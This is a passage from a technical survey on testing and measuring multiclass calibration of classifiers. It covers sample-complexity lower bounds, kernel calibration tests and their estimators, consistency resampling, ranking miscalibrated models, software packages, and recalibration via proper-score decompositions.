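A real classifier might be unable to make this exchange. If all 500 inputs in each group are identical, they must all receive the same prediction, and the nearest calibrated classifier outputs (0.5, 0.5) for everything, at a distance of 0.10. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) explains that a list of predictions and labels omits the information about the inputs needed to distinguish these cases. The literature on two classes calls the smaller value the lower distance and the larger one the true distance. The lower distance is at least a constant times the square of the true distance. Using the lower distance strengthens the theorem, because a classifier with a large lower distance also has a large true distance.

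The exponential sample requirement comes from the number of classes. For two classes, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that the smooth calibration error, which uses only test functions that change gradually with the prediction, approximates the lower distance within a constant factor. About 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate the smooth calibration error to within ε.

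The version for k classes, the full smooth calibration error, is the calibration error with respect to test functions w whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most ‖v − v′‖₁ between any two predictions v and v′. If the classifier output U instead of g(X), this error would be zero. Replacing U with g(X) changes both the weights and the residuals in proportion to the distance between U and g(X). Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the full smooth calibration error is at most four times the distance to calibration. The proof therefore uses a large smooth error to certify that a classifier is far from calibration.

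### Two cases that look the same

The proof constructs a calibrated case and a badly miscalibrated one that a test cannot tell apart until some prediction occurs twice. In both cases, each input receives a prediction vector drawn uniformly at random from the same large set V.

The vectors in V must be far apart, so Gopalan and colleagues build V greedily, adding any vector that is at least ε from every vector already chosen and at least 1/3 from every corner of the simplex. When no further vector qualifies, the balls of radius ε around the chosen vectors and the balls of radius 1/3 around the corners together cover the simplex. The volume of a ball in k − 1 dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power k − 1, so V must contain at least (c/ε)^(k − 1) vectors, for some constant c.

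For example, suppose there are 100 classes, and each vector gives probability 0.02 to 50 of them and 0 to the rest. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the 50 classes. Suppose we choose such sets one at a time, with each new set sharing at most 42 classes with every earlier one. Each choice rules out about 10¹⁶ sets, so the process yields almost 10¹³ vectors. Any two of them differ by 0.02 in at least 16 entries, so they are at least 0.32 apart. Let V consist of 10¹² of these vectors.

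In the calibrated case, each label is drawn independently from the predicted probabilities, so r(v) = v for every predicted vector v. If v occurs many times, its labels appear in proportions close to v.

In the miscalibrated case, each vector v has one fixed label, drawn from the probabilities v before any data is collected. Every input that receives v has this label, so the true proportions r(v) are a corner of the simplex. In the 100-class example, the fixed label has a predicted probability of 0.02 but occurs every time, so the L1 error is 1.96 for every vector, out of a possible 2.

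The fixed-label classifier is also far from calibration in the sense of the theorem. The test function that gives weight 1 to the fixed label of v and 0 to all other classes has an expected product of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 with the residual e_Y − g(X). Its weights may jump from 0 to 1 between two vectors, but the vectors are at least 0.32 apart, so multiplying all weights by 0.32 makes them change slowly enough. The full smooth calibration error is therefore at least 0.31, and the distance to calibration is at least a quarter of that, or about 0.08. This argument needs the separation because if vectors with different fixed labels were almost equal, a tiny movement could merge them into a calibrated group, as with 0.501 and 0.499.

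In both cases, the first time a vector v appears, its label has the distribution v. If all n vectors in the sample are different, the data therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and any test accepts with the same probability. But a valid test must accept with probability at least 2/3 in the first case and at most 1/3 in the second, so the sample must contain a repeated vector with probability at least 1/3.

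### The birthday calculation

Repeated vectors appear in samples much smaller than the number of possible vectors, |V|, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. A sample of n inputs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two inputs in a pair have the same vector with probability 1/|V|. With |V| = 10¹² and n = 10⁶, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 0.5. The probability of at least one match is about 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent.

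| Samples | Probability that some vector repeats |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 12% |
| 900,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% |
| 3,000,000 | 99% |

Every valid test therefore needs about 900,000 samples to reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated classifier from one whose average L1 error is 98 percent of the maximum.

A few million samples are also enough to distinguish this pair of cases. If a vector occurs twice, its two labels always agree in the fixed-label case, but agree only 2 percent of the time when they are fresh draws. Estimating r would take far more samples, since collecting 100 labels for each vector would require 10¹⁴. In general, repeats start to appear after on the order of √|V| samples. This is far fewer than estimating r requires, but it is still exponentially many when |V| is exponentially large. With 10²⁴ vectors, for example, the first repeats appear only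 after about 10¹² samples.

### Why a coarse grid does not help

A grid with a step of 0.1 has an enormous number of cells for 100 classes, but with a fixed step the number of cells grows only polynomially with the number of classes, k. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, round every probability down to a multiple of 1/λ and show that this gives at most C(λ + k, k) cells. For λ = 10, this bound grows like the tenth power of k.

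This does not contradict the theorem, because the proof relies on differences between vectors that such a grid rounds away. In the 100-class example, every entry of every vector is 0 or 0.02. Rounding down to a multiple of 0.1 turns them all into 0, so all 10¹² vectors fall in the same cell. Within that cell, the errors of the fixed-label classifier almost cancel, so the binned error is close to zero.

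In the theorem, separation is the L1 distance between whole vectors, so small differences add up. Two vectors that differ by 0.02 in sixteen probabilities are 0.32 apart. A grid fine enough to separate them needs a step of 0.02 and can have up to 2 × 10⁴⁰ cells. More generally, keeping the vectors in each cell within a fixed L1 distance of each other requires a step that shrinks roughly like 1/k, so the number of cells grows exponentially in k.

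Requiring the test functions to be smooth doesn't avoid the problem either, because a function on the simplex can change slowly and still take unrelated values at exponentially many well-separated points. The proof gives a lower bound of the same form for deciding whether the full smooth calibration error is zero or at least α.

### The limits of the theorem

The worst-case lower bound applies to tests that must work for every classifier, and the classifiers in the proof spread their predictions evenly over an exponentially large set. A trained network's predictions may cover far less of the simplex, for instance because it usually divides nearly all the probability between two or three classes, and the theorem provides no bound for such a network.

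A small sample is enough to detect many miscalibrated classifiers. If a network's top class is correct only 80 percent of the time when the network gives it a probability of 0.9, a few hundred such predictions will usually reveal the error. But a small sample cannot rule out every large calibration error when the test makes no assumptions about the classifier.

The bound is trivial when the distance α exceeds the constant c. The proof gives c a value of roughly 0.01, so the formula by itself guarantees exponential growth only for distances below that. This limit is partly due to the general construction, since the vectors in the 100-class example give a distance of about 0.08.

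The theorem is about how many samples a test needs, so it applies even to a test with unlimited computing power. Computing time is a separate obstacle. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) studies the true distance for two classes when there are finitely many possible inputs. With M possible inputs, order M/ε² samples are enough to estimate the distance to within ε, and a similar argument about repeats shows that at least order √M/ε are necessary. But calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard even when the whole distribution is known, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The paper also gives an approximation algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy ε.

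Testing strong calibration with a manageable sample therefore requires an assumption about the classifier or a weaker measure of error. Kernel tests can be computed for any number of classes, but they too must miss some large errors unless the sample is exponentially large.

### Few distinct predictions

The simplest helpful assumption is that the classifier outputs only N different vectors, with N much smaller than the sample size n. Each vector then occurs many times, and one can compare it with its label proportions. The average L1 error of these estimated proportions is at most √(kN/n), so reducing it to ε takes about kN/ε² samples. With 10 classes, 100 vectors and ε = 0.05, that is 400,000. For fixed N, the number of samples grows in proportion to k instead of exponentially, and this holds however r varies from one vector to the next.

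*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an exact test of this kind for two classes. For each distinct prediction, the test compares the number of labels in class 1 with the binomial distribution that the prediction implies, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. For more classes, the multinomial distribution would replace the binomial.

A developer can make prediction vectors repeat by rounding a neural network's outputs to a fixed list of vectors. If rounding moves each prediction by at most ε and the rounded classifier is strongly calibrated, the original classifier is within ε of calibration. However, a list that comes within ε of every point in the simplex must be exponentially long, for the same reason that V can be exponentially large. A short list works only if the network's predictions already cluster around a few vectors. Otherwise,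 rounding moves some predictions a long way, and testing the rounded classifier reveals little about the original.

### A smooth calibration function

Another option is to assume that similar predictions have similar errors, meaning that the residual r(v) − v changes only gradually with v. This rules out the fixed-label case, where r jumps from one corner of the simplex to another between neighbouring vectors. Samples with nearby predictions then help estimate the error at v, so exact repeats of v are no longer needed.

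Lee and colleagues worked out how much this assumption helps. They describe smoothness by a number s. For s = 1, the residual changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the prediction, and for s = 2 the same is true of its slope. Their test, T-Cal, can detect an average error of order

n^(−2s/(4s + k − 1)),

and they prove that no test can detect errors of a smaller order under the same assumption. Solving for n shows that detecting an error of size ε takes a number of samples proportional to (1/ε)^(2 + (k − 1)/(2s)). For s = 1, the exponent includes the same (k − 1)/2 as in the theorem of Gopalan and colleagues. The following table gives the factor by which the sample must grow to detect an error half as large.

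| Classes | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 91 | 19 |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁸ |

If the form of the error were known up to a few parameters, the factor would be 4. Smoothness brings the requirement close to this for two or three classes. With 100 classes, smoothness helps only if s is large, which is a very strong assumption.

Testing requires some smoothness, because a residual that is only continuous can oscillate arbitrarily fast between positive and negative values. Lee and colleagues prove that, without smoothness, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent cannot guarantee more than a 5 percent chance of detecting an average error of 0.1, however large the sample. Their lower bound for smooth residuals uses a milder form of the same construction. They divide part of the simplex into many small cubes, and in each cube they move a little probability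 from class 2 to class 1 or the other way, choosing the direction at random. A single label in a cube gives no information about the direction, just as a single label gives none in the fixed-label case.

T-Cal accordingly works by comparing pairs of inputs. It divides the simplex into cells, and for each pair of inputs i and j in the same cell it multiplies their residuals:

(e_{y_i} − g(x_i)) · (e_{y_j} − g(x_j)).

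For a calibrated classifier, the product of residuals from two different inputs is zero on average, because the labels are independent and each residual averages zero. If the classifier is miscalibrated in the same direction throughout a cell, the products are positive on average. The statistic divides the sum of the products in each cell by the number of inputs there, then adds up the results. Leaving out the product of each residual with itself removes the upward bias that ordinary binned estimates have in small cells.

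The best number of cells depends on the smoothness s. For 10,000 samples and s = 1, the formula gives 441 cells with 3 classes and 262,144 cells with 10 classes. With 10 classes, most cells are empty, but if the predictions are spread evenly, about 190 pairs of samples share a cell, and all the evidence comes from these pairs. Since s is usually unknown, an adaptive version of the test tries several cell sizes and adjusts for the number of attempts, which increases the smallest detectable error by a logarithmic factor.

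The detection guarantee also assumes that predictions are spread fairly evenly over the simplex, with a density between two positive constants. This assumption is doubtful for networks whose predictions cluster near the corners. The limit on false alarms does not require smoothness, so a rejection remains meaningful even if the residual is irregular, but a failure to reject is harder to interpret.

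Lee and colleagues define T-Cal for the full vector, but their experiments on real images use only the highest probability, which reduces the problem to two classes. On ImageNet, they tested a DenseNet after applying several corrections to its probabilities. The test did not reject the version corrected with a polynomial, but it rejected the one corrected by isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function. The ordinary binned errors of these two versions, 0.62 and 0.63 percent, were too close to separate them. These experiments do not show how well T-Cal works on whole vectors with many classes.

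### Giving small cells less weight

Bairaktari and Nguyen make no assumption about the classifier and change the measure of error instead. For each cell B of their grid and each class y, let

a(B, y) = P(g(X) ∈ B) · |average of g_y(X) − 1{Y = y} in B|.

Their error is the sum of a(B, y)^p over all cells B and classes y, raised to the power 1/p. For p = 1, this is the usual binned L1 error. As p grows, the largest terms dominate, and in the limit p = ∞ the error equals the largest a(B, y).

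The important detail is that the cell's probability is inside the power. Other calibration errors with a power p, including the one that T-Cal uses, average the p-th powers of the residuals, so that a million rare cells can together count as much as one common cell. With the probability inside the power, rare cells lose weight. If every cell in some collection has probability at most β, the collection adds at most 2β^(p − 1) to the sum. Choosing

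β = ε^(p/(p − 1)) / 2^(1/(p − 1))

makes this at most ε^p, so these cells alone cannot produce an error above ε. At most 1/β cells can have a larger probability, regardless of the number of classes. For p = 1 the argument fails, because β^(p − 1) equals 1 however small β is.

Bairaktari and Nguyen prove that for every p > 1, 1/β² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that the number depends on k only logarithmically. That many samples are even enough to correct the classifier to an error of at most ε, with almost no increase in squared loss. For ε = 0.1, the requirements are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

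| p | Cells that can matter | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 1.5 | 4,000 | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1.1 | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁸ |

The drawback is that errors spread over many cells almost disappear. Suppose a classifier's predictions fall equally often into 100 cells, and in each cell the predicted probability is 0.5 too high for one class and 0.5 too low for another. The average L1 error is 1, but the error for p = 2 is only 0.07, so the classifier would meet a target of 0.1. For the fixed-label classifier with 10¹² vectors, the error for p = 2 would be about one millionth, even on a grid fine enough to give each vector its own cell.

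This measure therefore suits users who care about predictions that occur often. It is of little use to someone who has to rely on each predicted vector, because almost every vector is rare when there are many classes. Projected smooth calibration restricts the test functions instead of ignoring rare cells.

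## Statistical tests of strong calibration

One can test whether the data are compatible with a calibration error of zero, rather than estimate the size of the error. The null hypothesis is that the classifier is strongly calibrated, meaning that r(g(X)) = g(X) with probability 1. The user chooses a statistic that tends to be large for miscalibrated classifiers, calculates it from n labelled inputs, and then finds the p-value, which is the probability that a calibrated classifier would give a value at least as large. A user who rejects calibration only when the p-value is at most 0.05 will wrongly reject a calibrated classifier at most 5 percent of the time.

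A p-value can be more informative than a raw estimate of calibration error because it takes chance and bias into account. Together, these explained nearly all of LeNet's binned error on CIFAR-10 with cells of equal size. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that, of two classifiers, the one with the larger estimated error can also have the larger p-value, so that a test rejects the hypothesis of calibration only for the other. However, a p-value does not measure the size of the error, and with enough data even a trivial error gives a p-value close to zero.

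### Consistency resampling

To calculate a p-value, one needs the distribution of the statistic under calibration. Consistency resampling, which Bröcker and Smith introduced for weather forecasts in 2007, simulates it:

1. Calculate the statistic, such as the binned error, from the real predictions and labels.
2. Draw n predictions at random, with replacement, from the n real ones.
3. For each drawn prediction v, draw a new label with probabilities v.
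4. Recalculate the statistic from the new predictions and labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the new statistic is at least as large as the real one.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues applied this test to LeNet while training it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from five different starting points. The versions with the best logarithmic loss on validation data were quite consistently miscalibrated according to the test. This can happen because the logarithmic loss also rewards accuracy. Widmann and colleagues later found that consistency resampling with a binned error rejects calibrated classifiers too often, which weakens the result.

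Drawing the predictions with replacement can cause this. Suppose a calibrated classifier's predictions are all close to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the cells are so small that each prediction falls in its own cell. The binned error then averages 0.54 in total variation distance. In a resampled dataset, some predictions are missing and others appear two or three times, so some cells contain several labels, whose deviations from the predictions partly cancel. The resampled error therefore averages about 0.41. With 250 predictions, random variation around these averages is about 0.01, so the test would almost always reject this calibrated classifier.

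A test of strong calibration can keep the real predictions and redraw each label from its predicted probability vector. If the classifier is strongly calibrated, the real labels are also independent draws from these vectors, so any statistic has the same distribution on the real and redrawn datasets, at any sample size. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + m), where m is the number of redraws and c is the number of those with a statistic at least as large as the real one. This gives the correct false-alarm rate, but the test's power, the probability that it rejects a miscalibrated classifier, depends on the statistic.

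### The kernel calibration error

Widmann and colleagues proposed a statistic that needs neither cells nor an estimate of the calibration function r. For each pair of inputs i and j, it multiplies the two residuals, weighted by the similarity of the predictions:

h_ij = (e_{Y_i} − g(X_i))ᵀ K(g(X_i), g(X_j)) (e_{Y_j} − g(X_j)).

K is a matrix-valued kernel, which assigns a k × k matrix to each pair of predictions. The simplest choice is a scalar similarity κ times the identity matrix, which makes h_ij equal to κ times the dot product of the residuals.

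The Euclidean distance between the predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is 0.141, so κ = exp(−distance/0.5) is 0.754. Suppose the first label is class 1, which gives the residual (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). If the second label is also class 1, its residual is (0.5, −0.4, −0.1), the dot product is 0.33 and h is about 0.25. If the second label is class 2, its residual is (−0.5, 0.6, −0.1), the dot product is −0.37 and h is about −0.28. If it is class 3, h is about −0.13. If the classifier is calibrated, these three second labels have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the average of h is exactly zero. If the classifier makes similar errors for similar predictions, the average over pairs is positive.

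The population average of h is the squared kernel calibration error. It is also a calibration error with respect to a family of test functions. The kernel generates functions w by adding up terms K(v, u)c for various predictions u and weight vectors c, and it also defines a norm that limits their size. Let

m(v) = E[K(v, g(X)) (e_Y − g(X))],

which is the average residual, weighted by similarity to v. For every w, the expectation E[w(g(X)) · (e_Y − g(X))] equals the inner product of w and m. Among functions of norm at most 1, the largest value is therefore the norm of m, and the square of that norm is the average of h. Searching all bounded functions would lead to overfitting, but here the best function has an explicit formula.

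The kernel determines whether the error detects all miscalibration. If κ is always 1, m is the overall average residual, and the error is zero for every marginally calibrated classifier. If κ(v, u) = v · u, the test functions are linear in the prediction. The error is still zero for the classifier whose six predictions are all wrong, because any two predictions that give a class the same probability have opposite residuals.

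A universal kernel avoids such gaps because its functions can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on the simplex. If a classifier is not strongly calibrated, some continuous test function has a positive expected product with the residual. Any of the kernel's functions close enough to this test function also has a positive expected product with the residual, and rescaling it to norm 1 keeps the product positive. The kernel calibration error is therefore zero only under strong calibration. The Gaussian kernel and the exponential (Laplacian) kernel in the example are both universal.

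### Three estimators

Widmann and colleagues give three ways to estimate the squared error from n labelled predictions.

| Estimator | Average of h over | Bias | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | All n² pairs, including each input with itself | Upward | n² |
| Unbiased quadratic | All n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different inputs | None | n² |
| Unbiased linear | The pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on | None | n |

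The bias comes from pairing inputs with themselves, since h_ii cannot be negative. For calibrated predictions of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the bias is 0.54/n. The unbiased estimators can be negative even though the true value cannot.

The linear estimator takes little computation, but it discards nearly all the pairs. For the six-prediction classifier and the kernel above, the squared kernel calibration error is 0.0011. With 1,000 predictions, the quadratic estimator uses 499,500 pairs, and its standard deviation for a calibrated classifier with the same predictions is about 0.0003, so a test would usually detect the error. The linear estimator uses 500 pairs and has a standard deviation of about 0.01, nine times the squared error. Reducing this to 0.0003 would take about a million predictions. The quadratic estimator is usually fast enough anyway. In 2019, Widmann and colleagues computed it in around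 0.1 seconds on an ordinary computer for 1,000 predictions and 1,000 classes.

### Turning the estimates into tests

The simplest tests use bounds that hold for every calibrated classifier and every sample size. If κ is at most 1, the bound for either unbiased estimator T is

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(−⌊n/2⌋ t²/8).

For 250 predictions and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test rejects only if T reaches 0.44. The corresponding threshold for the biased estimator is 0.095. By comparison, a two-class classifier that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) when every label belongs to class 1 has a squared kernel calibration error of 0.5.

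Asymptotic tests instead approximate the distribution of the estimator for large n. The linear estimator is an average of independent terms, so it is approximately normal. The test divides the estimator by its estimated standard error and compares the result with the standard normal distribution.

The quadratic estimator behaves differently because its pairs share inputs. Under strong calibration, its random variation shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and n times the estimate converges to a weighted sum of centred chi-squared variables. The weights depend on the kernel and the distribution of the predictions. Widmann and colleagues therefore approximate the estimator's distribution with a bootstrap that resamples the data and subtracts averages from the h values, so that the resampled statistic behaves as it would under calibration.

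### The 2019 simulation

Widmann and colleagues compared these tests on artificial data with 10 classes. Each dataset had 250 predictions, drawn so that most lay near the edges of the simplex, as a trained network's predictions often do. They used an exponential kernel with total variation distance, and three models for the labels:

| Model | How the labels arise | True error (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
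| M1 | From the predicted probabilities | 0 |
| M2 | Half from the predicted probabilities, half always class 1 | 0.45 |
| M3 | Uniformly at random, whatever the prediction | 0.71 |

In 10,000 repetitions of the experiment for each model, consistency resampling with the binned error rejected the calibrated model M1 more often than the significance level allows. The tests based on distribution-free bounds had little power. The asymptotic kernel tests rejected M1 at about the intended rate and were quite powerful against M2 and M3, especially the quadratic test.

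This is good evidence that the false-alarm rate is right, but less convincing evidence of power, because M2 and M3 have very large errors. M2's errors are also systematic, since every prediction gives class 1 too little probability. The six-prediction classifier, by contrast, has an error of 0.1, and its errors for neighbouring predictions have opposite signs.

Further experiments used up to 1,000 classes, still with 250 predictions. The bias of the binned error grew with the number of classes, and its estimates were high even for calibrated models. The p-values from consistency resampling also became less reliable, though less so when the bins adapted to the data. The kernel estimators did not deteriorate in the same way.

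However, in some experiments with 100 and 1,000 classes, the linear estimator's distribution had several peaks, so a normal approximation would be poor. The peaks probably arise because matching labels are rare. If labels are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the 125 pairs usually contain no match and occasionally one, and a single match raises the estimate noticeably.

### Errors that the test can hardly detect

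With a universal kernel, the quadratic test is consistent, meaning that its power against any fixed miscalibrated classifier approaches 1 as the sample grows. Consistency does not limit how large a sample each classifier requires, so it is compatible with the exponential lower bound on the number of samples, which applies to a single sample size that works for every classifier.

The fixed-label classifier with 10¹² prediction vectors has an average L1 error close to the maximum, but its squared kernel calibration error is only about 10⁻¹². The fixed labels of two different vectors are independent draws from their predicted probabilities, so the product of their residuals averages zero. Only pairs with the same vector contribute to the kernel error, and the probability of such a pair is 10⁻¹². If the bandwidth (0.5 in the example above) equals the typical distance between predictions, the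 quadratic test would need roughly 10¹¹ predictions to detect the miscalibration.

Errors that alternate in sign are hard to detect even with two classes. Suppose the predicted probability is too high in one narrow interval, too low in the next, and so on. The function m averages over neighbouring intervals, so the errors nearly cancel. With an exponential kernel, making the intervals ten times narrower leaves the average L1 error unchanged but reduces the squared kernel calibration error about a hundredfold, so the quadratic test needs about a hundred times as many predictions.

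Other statistics have the same limitation. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) sorts two-class predictions by their probability and averages the products of neighbouring residuals, which requires no bandwidth. This average converges to the true squared error for any fixed classifier, but the paper also constructs a sequence of increasingly irregular error patterns for which the average's expected value gets arbitrarily close to zero while the true error does not. It also states that if a classifier's predictions can take every value near 0.5, any estimator of the squared error is off by at least 0.125 on average in the worst case, however large the sample. In the paper's experiments, tests based on the sorted predictions performed about as well as the kernel tests. The method does not carry over directly to more classes because whole prediction vectors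 have no natural order.

### Kernel and bandwidth

The bandwidth determines which errors the test detects best, as shown below for the six-prediction classifier and an exponential kernel with Euclidean distance.

| Bandwidth | Squared kernel calibration error | Standard deviation under calibration, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0033 | 0.00025 |
| 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

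With a bandwidth of 5, all predictions count as nearly identical, so their errors mostly cancel and random variation hides the rest. The narrowest kernel does best here because the same six vectors recur. It would also help with the 10¹² fixed-label vectors, because the statistic would then depend almost entirely on repeated predictions, so a few million samples would be enough. But if a network never repeats a prediction and its errors change slowly across the simplex, a very narrow kernel discards almost all the useful pairs.

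Widmann and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between predictions, a rule called the median heuristic. Because this rule ignores the labels, it does not increase the false-alarm rate, whereas trying many bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value would. The rule is a reasonable default, but errors may not vary on the scale of the median distance. Widmann and colleagues left the influence of the kernel and its bandwidth to future research.

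*h-calibration* (2025) argues that the curse of dimensionality makes kernel methods unsuitable for strong calibration. It objects to adjusting predictions to minimize a kernel error, because this can lead to overfitting. The objection does not apply to the false-alarm rate of a test whose kernel is fixed in advance, although high dimension does reduce the test's power against irregular errors.

### When a test does not reject

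If a test fails to reject calibration, the classifier may be calibrated, or the test may have had too little power. Widmann and colleagues' results show that low power is often a realistic explanation. They tested pretrained networks, including ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet and MobileNet, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

| Test | p-values for the networks |
|---|---|
| Quadratic estimator, asymptotic | 0 for all |
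| Linear estimator, asymptotic | 0.18 to 0.91 |
| Distribution-free bounds | Mostly 0.99 to 1 |

The linear test rejected none of the networks, while the quadratic test rejected all of them on the same predictions and labels. A non-rejection is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of which errors the test would probably have detected. For example, one can simulate labels from probabilities that differ from the predictions by a specified amount and count how often the test rejects. Even then, the conclusion covers only the simulated error patterns.

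A rejection is firmer evidence, but it does not show that the calibration error is large enough to matter. If every network fails the test, the p-values also provide no way to choose between them.

### Ranking classifiers that are all miscalibrated

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) developed a measure for this purpose in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*. They argue that the kernel calibration error is poorly suited to ranking because it depends on how often each prediction occurs. An equivalent definition of strong calibration shows why. If an artificial label Z is drawn from each prediction g(X), the classifier is strongly calibrated exactly when the pairs (g(X), Y) and (g(X), Z) have the same joint distribution. The kernel calibration error measures the distance between these two distributions, both of which include the frequency of each prediction. Widmann, Lindsten and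 Zachariah used this definition in 2021 to extend kernel tests to continuous outcomes, as Glaser, Widmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests*.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic instead compare the distributions of Y and Z given the prediction. They represent each by a conditional mean operator, a linear map that takes the kernel representation of a prediction to the corresponding label distribution. The conditional kernel calibration error is the squared size of the difference between the two operators. For a classifier, the estimate amounts to a regression:

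1. Calculate the residuals e_{Y_i} − g(X_i).
2. Fit a function f of the prediction to them by kernel ridge regression, which penalizes functions with a large norm.
3. Take the squared norm of f.

If the classifier is calibrated, the residuals have no systematic relationship with the predictions, so f should be close to zero. The kernel adds the dot product of the two predictions to a Gaussian because the theory requires the kernel's functions to include linear ones.

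In the paper's two-class example, a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 for some inputs and 0.6 for the rest, but half of each group belongs to class 1. The kernel treats only identical predictions as similar. The three measures respond differently when the group sizes change. The L1 values correct an error in the paper, which swapped the weights of the two groups.

| Share of inputs with prediction 0.3 | Average L1 error | Squared kernel calibration error | Conditional kernel calibration error |
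|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.22 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 90 percent | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.10 |

The constant value is an advantage for some purposes. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic give the example of a hiring model whose measured calibration would otherwise depend on which applicants the company chose to interview. But a user who wants to know the average error under current conditions needs a measure that includes the frequencies.

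To test the ranking, they used LeNet, DenseNet, ResNet and a constant forecast of 0.1 per class on CIFAR-10. On all 10,000 test images, the conditional measure, the kernel calibration error and a binned error gave the same order, from best to worst: the constant forecast, ResNet, DenseNet and LeNet. They then repeated the ranking on 1,000 random draws of 500 images. The conditional measure reproduced the full order in only 700 of the trials, but this was a useful improvement on the kernel calibration error, which failed in nearly half. The reference order was itself an estimate. Such a ranking also does not reward informative predictions, since the constant forecast came first.

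A second experiment brightened or darkened 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 50 percent. The conditional measure always ranked a vision transformer above a ResNet, whereas the ranking by kernel calibration error changed with the brightness level. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic consider the stable ranking a success because they expect the label distribution given the prediction to stay roughly constant as brightness changes. This assumption is debatable, since a network may well be wrong more often at the same predicted probabilities when the images are dark.

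The measure was not proposed as a test, because its distribution under calibration is difficult to estimate. For classifiers, redrawing the labels while keeping the predictions fixed would provide that distribution. The part of the regression that takes the most computation depends only on the predictions, so it would only need to be done once.

### Software

Widmann and colleagues published three Julia packages: ConsistencyResampling.jl, CalibrationErrors.jl for the estimators and CalibrationTests.jl for the tests. *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities* (Marinho, 2026) documents the R package probcal, whose function cal_test() tests strong calibration. By default, the function uses the quadratic estimator with 999 bootstrap repetitions, which multiply the h values by random signs. It also offers the linear test, which is faster.

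The default bandwidth in probcal is 0.2 even for whole vectors, so the user has to select the median heuristic that Marinho recommends for them. The linear test pairs neighbouring rows of the data, so the rows should be in random order. If they are sorted by class, neighbours usually have the same label, which can make a calibrated classifier appear miscalibrated.

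## Recalibrating the vector and measuring what improves

When a network fails a calibration test, the standard repair is to leave the network unchanged and add a recalibration map, a function m from the simplex to itself that replaces each prediction v with m(v). The developer fits m on labelled inputs held out from training. The ideal map is the calibration function r, but r is unknown, so each method searches a simpler family of maps. The improvement a map brings on new data also estimates the calibration error. This estimate tends to be too low, whereas binned and kernel estimates from small samples tend to be too high.

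### Splitting a proper score

Let S(v, y) be a proper score, the loss from predicting v when the label is y. If the labels in a group have distribution q, predicting v for the whole group gives the average loss

S(v, q) = Σ_y q_y S(v, y).

Because the score is proper, predicting q itself gives the lowest average loss, H(q) = S(q, q). The excess d(v, q) = S(v, q) − H(q) is therefore never negative. For the Brier score,

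S(v, q) = ‖v − q‖² + 1 − ‖q‖²,

so d is the squared distance and H(q) is 1 − ‖q‖². For the logarithmic score, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy.

The inputs with prediction v have label distribution r(v), so their average loss is d(v, r(v)) + H(r(v)). Averaging over all predictions gives Bröcker's decomposition:

E[S(g(X), Y)] = E[d(g(X), r(g(X)))] + E[H(r(g(X)))].

The first term is the calibration error, or reliability. The second is the refinement error, which equals uncertainty minus resolution.

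Now apply a map m. It changes the prediction that each group receives but not the labels in the group, so the average loss becomes

E[d(m(g(X)), r(g(X)))] + E[H(r(g(X)))].

The second term is the same as before, and the first is zero if m = r. No map can do better, and therefore

calibration error = E[S(g(X), Y)] − min_m E[S(m(g(X)), Y)].

The calibration error is how much the score would improve if the best recalibration map were applied. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) note that r is the best map for every proper score. Within a restricted family of maps, however, the best one can depend on the score. Most of the methods below minimize the logarithmic score.

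The identity holds for the classifier whose six wrong predictions pass all the weaker checks. Every residual is (0.1, −0.1, 0) or its opposite, so the squared calibration error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Each prediction has squared length 0.46, and the classifier gives the true class an average probability of 0.46, so its Brier score is 1 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.54. The true proportions have an average squared length of 0.48, so predicting them instead gives a score of 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, an improvement equal to the squared calibration error of 0.02.

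### Maps built on log-probabilities

The most common maps multiply powers of the predicted probabilities and then divide by the total, so that the results sum to 1.

| Map | New probability of class y, before dividing by the total | Parameters for 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | v_y^(1/T) | 1 |
| Vector scaling | e^(b_y) · v_y^(a_y) | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | e^(b_y) · v_1^(W_y1) · … · v_k^(W_yk) | 10,100 |

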